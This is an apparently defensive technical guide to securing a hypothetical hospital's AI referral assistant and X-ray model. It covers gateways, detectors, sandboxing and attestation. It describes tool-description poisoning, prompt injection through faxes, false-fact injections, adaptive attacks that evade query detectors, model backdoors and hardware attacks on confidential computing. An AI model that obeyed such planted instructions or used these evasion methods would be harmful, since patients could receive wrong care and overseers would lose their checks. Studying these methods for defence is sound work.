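Suppose the referral assistant reads medications through a tool on the EHR supplier's server. An intruder there edits the tool's description, instructing agents to include the whole fax with every query. The tool's name hasn't changed, so the gateway still allows the call. Chen and colleagues found that agents often trust the descriptions that come with their tools, so the assistant may well comply.

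Pinning detects changes to how a tool is described after the hospital has reviewed it. Someone at the hospital reviews the tool's name, description and input format, and the gateway stores a fingerprint of them, which is a short code computed from the text that almost any edit would change. The gateway recomputes the fingerprint each time it receives the tool list. If the fingerprint has changed, the gateway blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The July revision should make this simpler, because Model Context Protocol servers no longer give different lists to different connections.

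Pinning blocks a tool even when the change to its description is a harmless correction. It also covers only the description, not the program behind it, so the supplier's server could start copying every query to an attacker while the description stayed the same. If the hospital runs the tool itself, it can pin the software version too. Otherwise it has to limit what data the tool receives, check what the tool returns and require notice of changes in the contract. Kearns recommended pinning or verifying tool definitions but didn't test either, so the study doesn't show how much they help.

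### Traffic that misses the gateway

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. A developer might leave a test address for the model open, or an old API might keep running unnoticed. The invented hospital scans for such addresses and asks the supplier to accept its key only from the gateway. NIST also recommends that services inside the network check identities themselves, because an intruder there may find a way around the gateway, so the EHR checks the assistant's key again.

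AI inside a supplier's product is harder to control. When the EHR supplier's servers send notes to a model, the traffic may never cross the hospital's network. If it doesn't, the hospital can't limit or filter it, even with a better gateway. The hospital can ask the supplier for evidence of equivalent checks, or leave the feature off.

### Outages

If every request passes through one gateway, a fault in it stops them all. Even a gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A second gateway helps if a machine fails, but not if someone applies the same bad setting to both.

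When the gateway fails, staff may want to connect the systems directly to the models until it works again. The invented hospital forbids this because it would remove the identity checks, limits and PHI filter. Instead, clerks process referrals by hand, and radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival unless a doctor calls about an urgent one.

Separate gateways for the two AI systems would prevent one fault from stopping both. NIST favours this approach because it keeps one application from using another's credentials. But separate gateways give the IT team more software to update, so a small hospital might reasonably choose a single gateway that it can maintain well.

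### Attacks on gateway software

A gateway that stores many keys is an attractive target. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* makes this point about LiteLLM, a popular open-source AI gateway that attackers exploited twice within five weeks in 2026.

On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public repository for Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used while building its software. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because that version used fixed releases of its components instead of downloading the latest ones.

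The April attack exploited a flaw in the gateway's first step, which checks the caller's key. The software inserted the key directly into a database query. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, from the National Vulnerability Database, explains that an attacker could send a specially written "key" and read the gateway's database without logging in. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the first known attempt came within 36 hours of the flaw becoming public. The attacker went straight to the tables that held suppliers' keys and didn't try the lists of users.

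A fix had been available for a week by then, so a hospital that installed updates promptly would have been protected. One that had stayed on an older version as a precaution in March might still have been vulnerable. LiteLLM had advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later verified release, but the April flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. Staying on one version protects against a malicious update but also leaves old flaws in place. A hospital therefore needs a fast way to test and install security fixes, separate from its slower review of new features.

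Exposed patient data may be a worse loss for a hospital than stolen keys. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* notes that such a gateway also holds prompts and responses, which in a hospital would contain PHI. The invented hospital doesn't store prompts or responses in the gateway's database, and it keeps suppliers' keys in a separate secure store. It also blocks access to the gateway from the public internet, so an outsider couldn't have exploited the April flaw directly. An intruder who took over the gateway itself could still use its keys, so the hospital gives each key a spending limit and practises cancelling them all at once.

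## Detecting anomalies at the inference endpoint

The API gateway enforces fixed rules, so it lets through any request that breaks none of them, even one that contains hidden instructions. Anomaly detection looks for requests, answers or patterns that differ from normal use or resemble a known attack. At the hypothetical hospital, it runs beside the gateway, where it can read each request to the inference endpoint and each answer. Only the suppliers can see inside their models, so they have to run the detectors that need that access.

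A detector's sensitivity is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

### Two attacks among 10,000 requests

Suppose that 2 of the referral assistant's 10,000 daily requests are malicious, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it catches 1.9 attacks a day. It also raises about 100 false alarms a day on the other 9,998 requests, so fewer than 2% of its alarms correspond to attacks.

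If *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 1.9 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 1.9 | 49% |

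Perfect sensitivity would barely change these shares. People tend to overlook this because they focus on the detector's low error rate and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) recounts how Stefan Axelsson applied the concept to computer intrusions in 2000. Specialists make this mistake too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they only later traced to the base rate.

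That team would still rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack. A 400-bed hospital may not have enough analysts to do this. Erbacher assumes that one person can check 12 alerts an hour, so 100 false alarms a day would take more than eight hours every day, including weekends, for one detector on one system. Five minutes per alarm is probably too little if someone has to decide whether a summary is clinically wrong. Ten alarms a day would be manageable.

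A supplier may advertise accuracy instead, but that is nearly useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.98% of the assistant's requests correctly. *Dual-layer edge intelligence for secure real-time medical IoT* (Shaheen, Khan and Abbasi, 2026) reports 99.4% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% for a detector that screens network traffic before it reaches a model monitoring intensive care patients. These figures come from tests on a public dataset of network attacks. The system blocks whatever the detector flags, so in a real ward a false alarm could cut off a patient's genuine heart readings.

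An easy way to reduce false alarms is to screen each fax once instead of screening every request it leads to. The hypothetical hospital receives 2,000 referral faxes a day, each leading to five requests, so a 1% false positive rate would give 20 false alarms a day instead of 100.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent, the pair would catch 1.8 attacks a day with one false alarm. In practice, their mistakes are rarely independent, since a badly scanned page might confuse both. An attacker also needs to fool only one of the two. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining unrelated signals so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. This works only if any one signal can raise the alarm, which increases the number of false alarms. The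 hypothetical hospital records an alarm from either detector and interrupts work mainly when both agree.

### Images far from the training data

A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, on the way to its answer. A strange image should produce an embedding far from those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, define for an image *x* in essentially this form:

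$$D(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Here *z* is the embedding of the image, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average embedding of the training images in class *c* (such as "collapsed lung"), and *Σ*<sub>c</sub> is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers in those embeddings vary and how they vary together. *D* is the distance from *z* to the nearest class, and the detector raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold chosen by testing.

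The covariance matrix matters because some combinations of values are rarer than others. Suppose an embedding held only brightness and contrast, which usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average in both would score about 4. An image two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in contrast would score 40, although each value is just as unusual on its own.

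*FRODO* (2019) used this distance to reject images that a chest X-ray model should never receive, such as side views and pictures of other body parts. Subtler differences are much harder to detect. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks on chest X-rays without pacemakers or other devices, then tested whether the distance could detect pacemakers. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (perfect), it scored only 0.57 in one network when measured at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure it. The best layer scored 0.75, but a different layer was best for another kind of unfamiliar image, so nobody could choose the right one in advance.

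Anthony and Kamnitsas also combined four detectors at different depths, with thresholds chosen to suit the two tests. The combined system averaged 71% across two measures, the share of unfamiliar images it caught and the share of ordinary images it passed. If it scored equally on both, it would flag more than a quarter of ordinary X-rays. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites a similar weakness in the method, which is much worse at detecting unfamiliar classes in chest X-rays than in everyday photographs, apparently because X-ray classes look more alike.

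None of these tests involved an attacker, who would change an image as little as possible. The distance is therefore more useful for catching the wrong kind of image than for stopping evasion. The invented hospital rents its X-ray model and can't read the embeddings, so it asks the supplier to reject anything that isn't a frontal chest X-ray.

### Sequences of similar queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model has to experiment, repeatedly making small changes to an image and checking whether the model's answer changes. Some methods need tens of thousands of nearly identical queries. Because each image may look harmless, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes looking across queries for signs that someone is building an attack, rather than judging each image on its own.

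Blacklight, a later detector, divides each image into small windows, rounds off the pixel values and computes a short fingerprint of each window. It raises an alarm if many fingerprints match those of an earlier query. It compares queries from all accounts, so an attacker can't evade it just by using several accounts.

Harmless images can be similar too. Blacklight struggled with security-camera footage, in which the background never changes. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore added a second step, which looks at how confident the model is in its first answer as the similar queries go on. During an attack each query depends on the last, so the confidence follows a trend. In ordinary footage it should go up and down at random. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test:

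$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

where *n* is the number of queries, *r*<sub>k</sub> is the correlation between confidence scores *k* queries apart, and *h* is the largest gap considered. A large *Q* means that the scores depend on earlier ones. The detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it applies the test.

On varied photographs, the new detector caught every attack query on average, with a false positive rate of 6%. Blacklight caught 91% with a false positive rate of 42% at its recommended settings, or 54% with no false positives after tuning. The paper defines the false positive rate in two ways, so the 6% could be a share of the harmless images or a share of the alarms. Each test had 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless images, so the first definition gives 420 false alarms and the second gives about three. The first fits the other figures better. Erbacher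 found the same confusion across research on intrusion detection, with papers using incompatible formulas under one name, so a hospital should ask for the actual counts.

Attackers can adapt to these detectors. A method called OARS adjusts its queries based on which ones a detector rejects, until they get through. In tests reported in *AdvQDet* (2024), adaptive attacks had success rates of 37% to 100% against Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA. Lee, Fang and Chang evaded Blacklight with little probing by changing scattered pixels so that the fingerprints no longer matched.

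Newer detectors have performed better. AdvQDet reduced the success rate of OARS attacks to zero, and the detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reduced it to about 4%, roughly a twentieth of the rate against the two earlier detectors. But the newer detectors' own designers ran these tests, and later attackers may evade them, as others evaded Blacklight.

All of this work used everyday photographs or video. Hospitals have a similar problem to security cameras, because an intensive care patient may have a chest X-ray every day for weeks. The images look alike, and if the patient is recovering, the model's confidence may also follow a trend, which could set off both steps of the newer detector. The supplier should run this detector, since it needs the model's confidence scores and works best with traffic from every customer. The invented hospital can protect itself more simply by having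 its gateway block images from every account except the picture archive's.

### Text that gives the model orders

Text detectors scan a fax before it reaches the referral assistant. Some are small models trained on examples of injected text, while others prompt a language model to find text that doesn't belong.

Prompt-injection detectors work best on explicit commands. Sakib and colleagues tested one, PromptGuard 2, against two attacks that gave a medical model commands and six that tried to persuade it. PromptGuard 2 stopped both command attacks every time but had no effect on the six persuasive ones. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, did better on those six but flagged none of the persuasive passages from two other sets of tests.

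Even for commands, published results tend to be too optimistic because researchers often test defences against a fixed list of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an attacker revised after seeing the results. Across the defences on one small model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks got past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time.

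*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, in which an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

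The filter's task was easy because a program can search for a known secret. The invented hospital's gateway can search for another patient's record number in the same way. A wrong diagnosis has no fixed wording to search for, so the result doesn't apply to the attacks that could harm patients most.

### Injections without an open command

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that change the outcome of an agent's existing task rather than give it a new one. They built 90 cases set in offices, software projects and an online marketplace. In one, the agent has to settle a refund, and the user says that the order record decides the amount. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99.

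Each case has up to six kinds of attack with the same harmful result. The table gives the attacks' average success rate across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, without a defence and with one that detects and removes suspicious text. The referral examples are invented.

| What the planted text is about | Example in a referral | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
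| The goal | A request to mark the case urgent | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rules | A false hospital policy on priority | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A false warning about what a routine label will cause | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | A false claim that routine appointments have ended | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | A false explanation of a normal test result | 12.4% | 9.5% |
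| The current facts | A false claim that the hospital has already accepted the case as urgent | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The defence removed most attacks on the goal but left about two-thirds of the successful attacks on current facts. The attacks on facts read like ordinary information, so a detector has little to flag. The difference between the two kinds of attack remained when Zhang and colleagues rewrote them to avoid detection.

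One defence that restricted the agent's tools reduced average attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent still used the right tool with the wrong amount. A stricter system, which tracked where each value came from, reduced attack success to 1.3%, but its agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether a source has the authority to settle a question instead of whether its text sounds like an order. This suits referrals well, because a family doctor can say why they are referring a patient but can't decide the hospital's booking policy. The invented hospital therefore takes appointment rules and its own doctors' conclusions only from its own systems, whatever a fax claims. The idea doesn't help with a forged letter that lies about something its supposed author has the authority to report. Zhang and colleagues class such a lie as misinformation.

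### Checking claims against the patient's findings

In October 2026 Sakib and colleagues proposed a defence for medical multi-agent systems that doesn't look for injected text at all. It runs after the system has reached a decision and has four steps:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding (such as a symptom or test result) or a judgement (such as a diagnosis or recommendation).
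2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgements supports the decision. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the decision.
4. The defence removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

In one example, a newborn had been exposed to HIV and needed a preventive drug. After someone planted a note that experts recommended only reassurance, the system gave the same advice. The defence removed the note because the findings didn't support it, and the system then recommended the drug.

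Separating findings from judgements is essential because the planted text can otherwise serve as evidence for itself. Without that separation, the expert note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

On exam-style questions, the defence reduced attack success from 22–61%, depending on the system, to 4–7%. The best existing defence reduced it to 10–24%. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point.

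The *MPIB* benchmark is a harder test because the answers are free text. Of its 9,697 cases, 582 involve attacks through retrieved documents. A language model rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and 2 or more counts as harmful. The new defence reduced the share of harmful answers from 27–34% to 12–20%. Two defences proposed with the benchmark, stricter standing instructions and a filter that cleans retrieved documents, changed the share by at most 5 percentage points and sometimes raised it. Ratings of one system's answers by a second language model showed a similar improvement, from 145 harmful answers to 76, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one grader.

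Sakib and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence or adapted to the system. On 100 exam-style cases, attacks aimed at particular steps succeeded 3% to 14% of the time with the defence and 19% to 52% without it. An attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the text up to five times succeeded 27% to 35% of the time with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. A fax sender wouldn't normally see the answers needed to adapt in this way.

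The defence can also remove correct information. When Sakib and colleagues added a correct expert note to the exam questions, one system's accuracy rose from 89% to 98%, but the defence brought it back down to 93%. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Referral letters often contain a specialist's conclusion without findings that prove it, and clinicians may need the specialist's opinion most in those cases.

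The defence also doesn't check whether the findings are true. Its labelling instructions count a patient's medications as findings, so a forged drug list would pass. The invented hospital therefore keeps its calls about dangerous drugs. It uses the check to highlight unsupported claims for the clinician instead of deleting them, a use that Sakib and colleagues didn't test. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 exam-length records, or $4 a day for 2,000 referrals, though real records are longer.

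### Shifts in the model's answers

An attack that gets past every input check may still show up in the model's outputs. Suppose the X-ray model reads 200 images a day and marks 10% as urgent. The expected number is 20, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the expected number, which here means fewer than 8 or more than 32 urgent images. Over a week the expected number is 140 and the limits are about 107 and 173, so the hospital could notice a change of roughly a quarter, but not an attack that hides one patient's collapsed lung.

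Clinicians' corrections are another signal, but a single correction means little. Even with no attacker involved, the radiologists studied by Sridharan and colleagues removed at least one AI finding in almost half of cases. A sustained rise in corrections is worth investigating, especially if it is confined to one scanner or one referring practice. A fall may mean that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking. The hospital can tell which by looking at whether reviewers still catch the planted errors it already uses to test them.

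For language models, Aroua and colleagues describe real-time checks for personal identifiers and for shifts in the embeddings of prompts and answers. The invented hospital also tracks how often the referral assistant flags each practice's patients as urgent. If a practice's rate suddenly doubles, its patients may be sicker, or the practice may have found wording that triggers the flag.

### Disagreement between models

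A poisoned model gives consistent wrong answers, so checking it against its own past answers may not reveal the problem, but comparing it with other models might. MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) runs several differently built models on the same case and shows where they disagree instead of merging their answers. Abtahi and colleagues propose using it to detect poisoning. For an X-ray model, they would compare the current version with its two predecessors and with other suppliers' models.

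The hospital would first measure normal disagreement, because even honest experts disagree on difficult cases. Abtahi and colleagues say that radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases even in expert panels. The hospital would then look for disagreement that rises suddenly in one group of patients, clusters in time in a way that doesn't fit gradual change, or is concentrated around particular decisions.

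Language models can disagree widely even when no one is attacking them. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025), a proof of concept that involved no attack, the models proposed an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per case and as many as 59. An attack that added one more wrong diagnosis would be hard to detect amid that variation.

Abtahi and colleagues describe the scheme as unvalidated and list false alarms, computing costs and the burden on clinicians as open questions. The scheme would also do little against a malicious fax, because every model would read the same text. Two products may even share an underlying model and its backdoor. The invented hospital uses a smaller version of the scheme. For a month after each update, it runs the old X-ray model beside the new one, and a radiologist reviews the cases where they disagree. This can't reveal a backdoor that both versions share,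 but it needs only one extra model and no permanent staff.

### Which alarms should interrupt care

The right response depends on how often an alarm is wrong and what a false alarm costs the patient.

| Alarm | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image isn't a frontal chest X-ray | Block the AI analysis | The model can't read it, and a radiologist still can |
| Draft contains another patient's record number | Block the draft | The check is exact, and a clerk can process the fax |
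| Similar images from an unexpected account | Block the account's access to the model | Only the picture archive needs access |
| Text in a fax gives the model orders | Delay; a clerk processes the fax the same day | False alarms are common but cost little |
| Findings don't support a claim in a fax | Warn the clinician | The claim may be a correct specialist opinion |
| Similar images from the picture archive | Record | Repeated X-rays are normal |
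| Urgent flags, corrections or disagreements shift | Record and review weekly | No single request explains the change |

Processing flagged faxes by hand solves much of the false alarm problem. At Penn Medicine's rate of two minutes per fax, the hypothetical hospital's 20 false alarms a day would take a clerk 40 minutes. Patients can get their appointments before anyone works out whether the fax was an attack. If the hospital blocked those faxes instead, 20 referrals a day could go missing.

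An X-ray should never wait for a security check. If an alarm could lower an image's priority, an attacker could set one off deliberately to remove an urgent label. The invented hospital therefore lets an alarm move an image up the radiologists' worklist but never down. For weaker alarms, it allows the request and audits it later, a principle Preuveneers described to Zorz for emergency access.

The hospital also sends the same confirmation of receipt for every fax, whether or not the fax set off an alarm, because methods such as OARS work only if the attacker can learn which attempts a detector rejected.

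### Drift that looks like an attack

Most sudden changes in a model's behaviour will have causes other than an attack. One such cause is drift, a change in the data or in medical practice that makes a model's inputs differ from those it learned from. A new scanner may produce brighter images, and a new clinic may bring in older patients. Either can increase the Mahalanobis distance, the number of urgent labels and the rate of corrections, as an attack might. When Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks only on men's X-rays, the distance partly separated women's X-rays as unfamiliar, with a score of 0.72 at the best layer of one network.

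The first check is to send the model a fixed set of old X-rays again. If the outputs are the same as before, the model probably hasn't changed, but the incoming images have. If the outputs differ, the supplier may have updated the model, or someone may have tampered with it or with the connection. A model with a backdoor can pass this check, because the old images don't contain the backdoor's trigger.

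Next, the hospital divides the results by scanner, sender, patient group and date. If a new scanner is the cause, the change should appear in most of its images from the day it went into use, but not in images from other scanners. If the model starts missing pneumonia in one group of patients on every scanner, the new scanner is unlikely to be the cause. A radiologist can also read a sample of images without seeing the AI's answers to check whether patients really have become sicker.

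Comparing models may also help. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if differently built models agree with one another but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one supplier's model differs from all the others, that model is suspect. Like the rest of their scheme, this rule is untested.

These checks can miss an attack that starts on the day a new scanner arrives, because staff expect strange results then. They can also miss a slow attack if the system recalculates its baseline every month. The model could miss slightly more collapsed lungs each month without setting off an alarm. The hypothetical hospital therefore keeps its original baseline until a radiologist and a security analyst both approve a new one.

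## Isolated execution environments

Some attacks will get past both the gateway and the detectors, so the invented hospital also limits what a compromised program can do. An isolated execution environment restricts what a model or its tools can reach and what can reach them. Hospitals can build one from four layers, listed here from weakest to strongest: the network segment, the container, the virtual machine and hardware-protected memory.

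### Four layers of isolation

A network segment is a group of machines behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. If the fax server and document store have their own segment, an intruder on a reception computer can't connect to them directly. An intruder who controls one machine in the segment can still attack the others, and harmful data, such as a malicious fax, can travel over any allowed connection. The firewall barely slows traffic, but someone has to update the list whenever a system moves. Segments also help protect old devices, such as an X-ray machine whose maker no longer issues updates. When a hospital can't patch a device, the advice in the interview by Zorz is to change everything around it.

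*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on a hospital network of 100 devices and services in five groups. Exposure, a measure that gives compromised systems more weight if they are critical, was 56.3% higher in a connected network than in a segmented one. But the researchers chose all the probabilities themselves, including one that made links between groups about four times as likely in the connected network. The result supports segmentation in principle, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how much risk segmentation would remove.

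A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits which other files, programs and connections it can use. An intruder who takes over one program is confined to its container. However, all the containers on a machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and the intruder may get out through a flaw in the kernel or through any folder or key that staff have shared with the container. Programs in containers run at almost full speed. The main upkeep is rebuilding the containers regularly, because each carries its own copies of software libraries that need security fixes.

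A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among several virtual machines, so an intruder in one needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach another. Virtual machines usually run slightly slower, use some extra memory and add another operating system to patch. *Mior* (2026) explains that ordinary virtual machines rely on the hypervisor to keep customers apart. Whoever controls the hypervisor, which in a supplier's cloud is the cloud company, can read what is inside the virtual machines.

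Hardware-protected memory, or a trusted execution environment, is meant to keep out even the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and controls access to it. The main products are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel plans to phase out an older product, SGX, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Inputs and answers still pass in and out of the protected memory, and an observer may learn something from the timing of the computation.

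The slowdown depends on how much data moves in and out, so a hospital should ask for a test on its own kind of documents. Even a 10% slowdown would only lengthen a 20-second summary to 22 seconds. Upkeep is the bigger burden. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* says all relevant parties must install the company's security updates, and Intel has issued firmware fixes for flaws in TDX itself.

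### Where the hospital's AI systems run

The invented hospital rents both models, so they run on their suppliers' machines. The hospital controls the software that surrounds them.

| Component | Where it runs | Connections it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Fax server | Fax segment | Document store |
| Character-recognition software | New sandbox for each fax | None |
| Connecting program | Container inside a virtual machine | Document store and API gateway |
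| API gateway | Its own virtual machine | EHR and the two suppliers' endpoints |
| Picture archive | Imaging segment | API gateway |
| Referral assistant's model | Supplier's cloud, in protected memory if available | The hospital's gateway |
| Chest X-ray model | Supplier's cloud, in a virtual machine | None; it only answers requests |

The firewall blocks every outbound connection that isn't listed in the last column, which protects the hospital even if a program bypasses the gateway. Under these rules, the malicious LiteLLM versions could still have collected keys but probably couldn't have sent them to the attacker.

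The list of approved addresses has to name each one exactly. Approving everything hosted by a large cloud company would make the list easier to maintain, but would also allow data to reach a criminal who rents space there. The hospital also restricts domain-name lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. These controls don't stop data from going to an approved address, so the hospital still depends on the supplier to protect what it receives.

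### Separate environments for training, testing and live use

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends separate environments for training, testing and live use. The invented hospital trains no models, so it needs only a test environment and a live one. Its testers deliberately give the assistant hostile faxes, and a new version may misbehave unexpectedly. The test environment therefore has its own keys, uses invented patients and can't connect to the live EHR.

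Once the committee approves a version, the team copies the same container into the live environment instead of rebuilding it, because a rebuild might bring in an untested library. Both environments use the same firewall rules, apart from the addresses. Otherwise, the team might discover a missing rule only when a clinician is waiting for a summary.

A hospital that trains models needs a separate training environment, because training uses large amounts of PHI that testers and the live system don't need. Staff should review data before it enters this environment, since automatically copying everything from live use could bring in poisoned records.

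### Short-lived sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that a system creates for one risky job and then destroys. Opening a fax is risky because a specially made file could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it and take control of that software. The invented hospital opens each fax in a new, lightweight virtual machine with no network connection. The machine receives one file, returns the text and shuts down. If each sandbox takes two seconds to start, 2,000 faxes a day add about 67 minutes of computer time and no staff time.

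A sandbox protects the hospital from a malicious file but not from instructions in the letter's text.

Agents that write code need sandboxes too. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn a clinician's question into a database query or a Python program. A hospital could run that code on a temporary copy of the relevant records, so that a mistake couldn't damage the EHR. The code might still select the wrong patients, a danger that Xu and colleagues point out. The referral assistant doesn't need to write code, so the hospital doesn't let it run any.

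Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work, which could put one patient's details in another's summary or carry a hostile instruction from one fax to the next. The invented hospital starts a new session for each referral and deletes the temporary files afterwards. It also asks the supplier how long its service keeps prompts, since deleting the hospital's copy doesn't delete the supplier's. Without memory between sessions, the assistant can't learn from clinicians' corrections. If the same mistake keeps appearing, staff can add a line to the standing instructions through the hospital's change process.

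### Malicious code in model files

A model file mainly holds parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, but some formats can also hold commands. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used for models, rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file, and an attacker can add harmful ones. Loading the file then runs the attacker's code with the permissions of the program that loaded it, before the model has processed anything.

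The invented hospital never handles the files of its rented models, but its character-recognition software includes a small model that runs on site. The hospital accepts this model only in a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and their descriptions but no executable code. If a supplier offers only an older format, the team can convert the file in a sandbox. Any scripts that come with the model could still be unsafe, so someone has to review them separately.

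The Health Sector Coordinating Council also requires hashes and digital signatures to verify a model before deployment. A hash is a fingerprint of the file, like the ones the gateway stores for tool descriptions. If the hash comes from the same web page as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A signature is better evidence because the supplier creates it with a private key, and the hospital checks it with a public key that it obtained separately. To get a altered model past this check, an attacker would have to steal the private key or alter the model before the supplier signs it.

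A valid signature confirms that the hospital received the model its supplier signed, but it can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learned in training. The backdoor is a pattern in the model's parameters, so the file contains no suspicious command and a safe file format doesn't remove it. The supplier may sign the model in good faith without knowing about the backdoor.

### Remote attestation

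When a model runs in a supplier's cloud, the hospital can't inspect the machine. Remote attestation lets it check which software started there before it sends any patient data. For a protected virtual machine, a typical check has six steps:

1. The hospital obtains the expected measurement of the approved software, which is a hash of the files that the virtual machine should start from.
2. The virtual machine starts, and the hardware measures the software that it actually loads.
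3. The hospital sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number, a new public key from the virtual machine, the firmware version and whether debugging is on.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the other values with what it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine should be able to decrypt the data key and read the referrals.

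A large language model runs mostly on graphics processors, which also need attestation. Every software update changes the measurement, so if the supplier installs one without telling the hospital, the check fails and the assistant stops receiving referrals. The contract should therefore require the supplier to send each new measurement in advance.

Remote attestation has a further weakness, because its report on the software doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into how an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

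### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, which needed parts costing $50 to $1,000. Both worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer DDR5 memory for less than $1,000. Their interposer only read memory traffic, which was enough because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so the researchers could match encrypted values to known ones. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date and used it to sign false attestation reports. They also ran an unprotected language-model application that still passed the attestation check for Nvidia's graphics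 processors.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues went further in *DDRop* (2026) with an interposer that costs $159 to build. It silently discards data on its way to memory, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and it passed attestation. If an attacker did this at the assistant's supplier, the hospital could send its data key to a malicious machine. The researchers could also read another customer's protected memory, but they showed this only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

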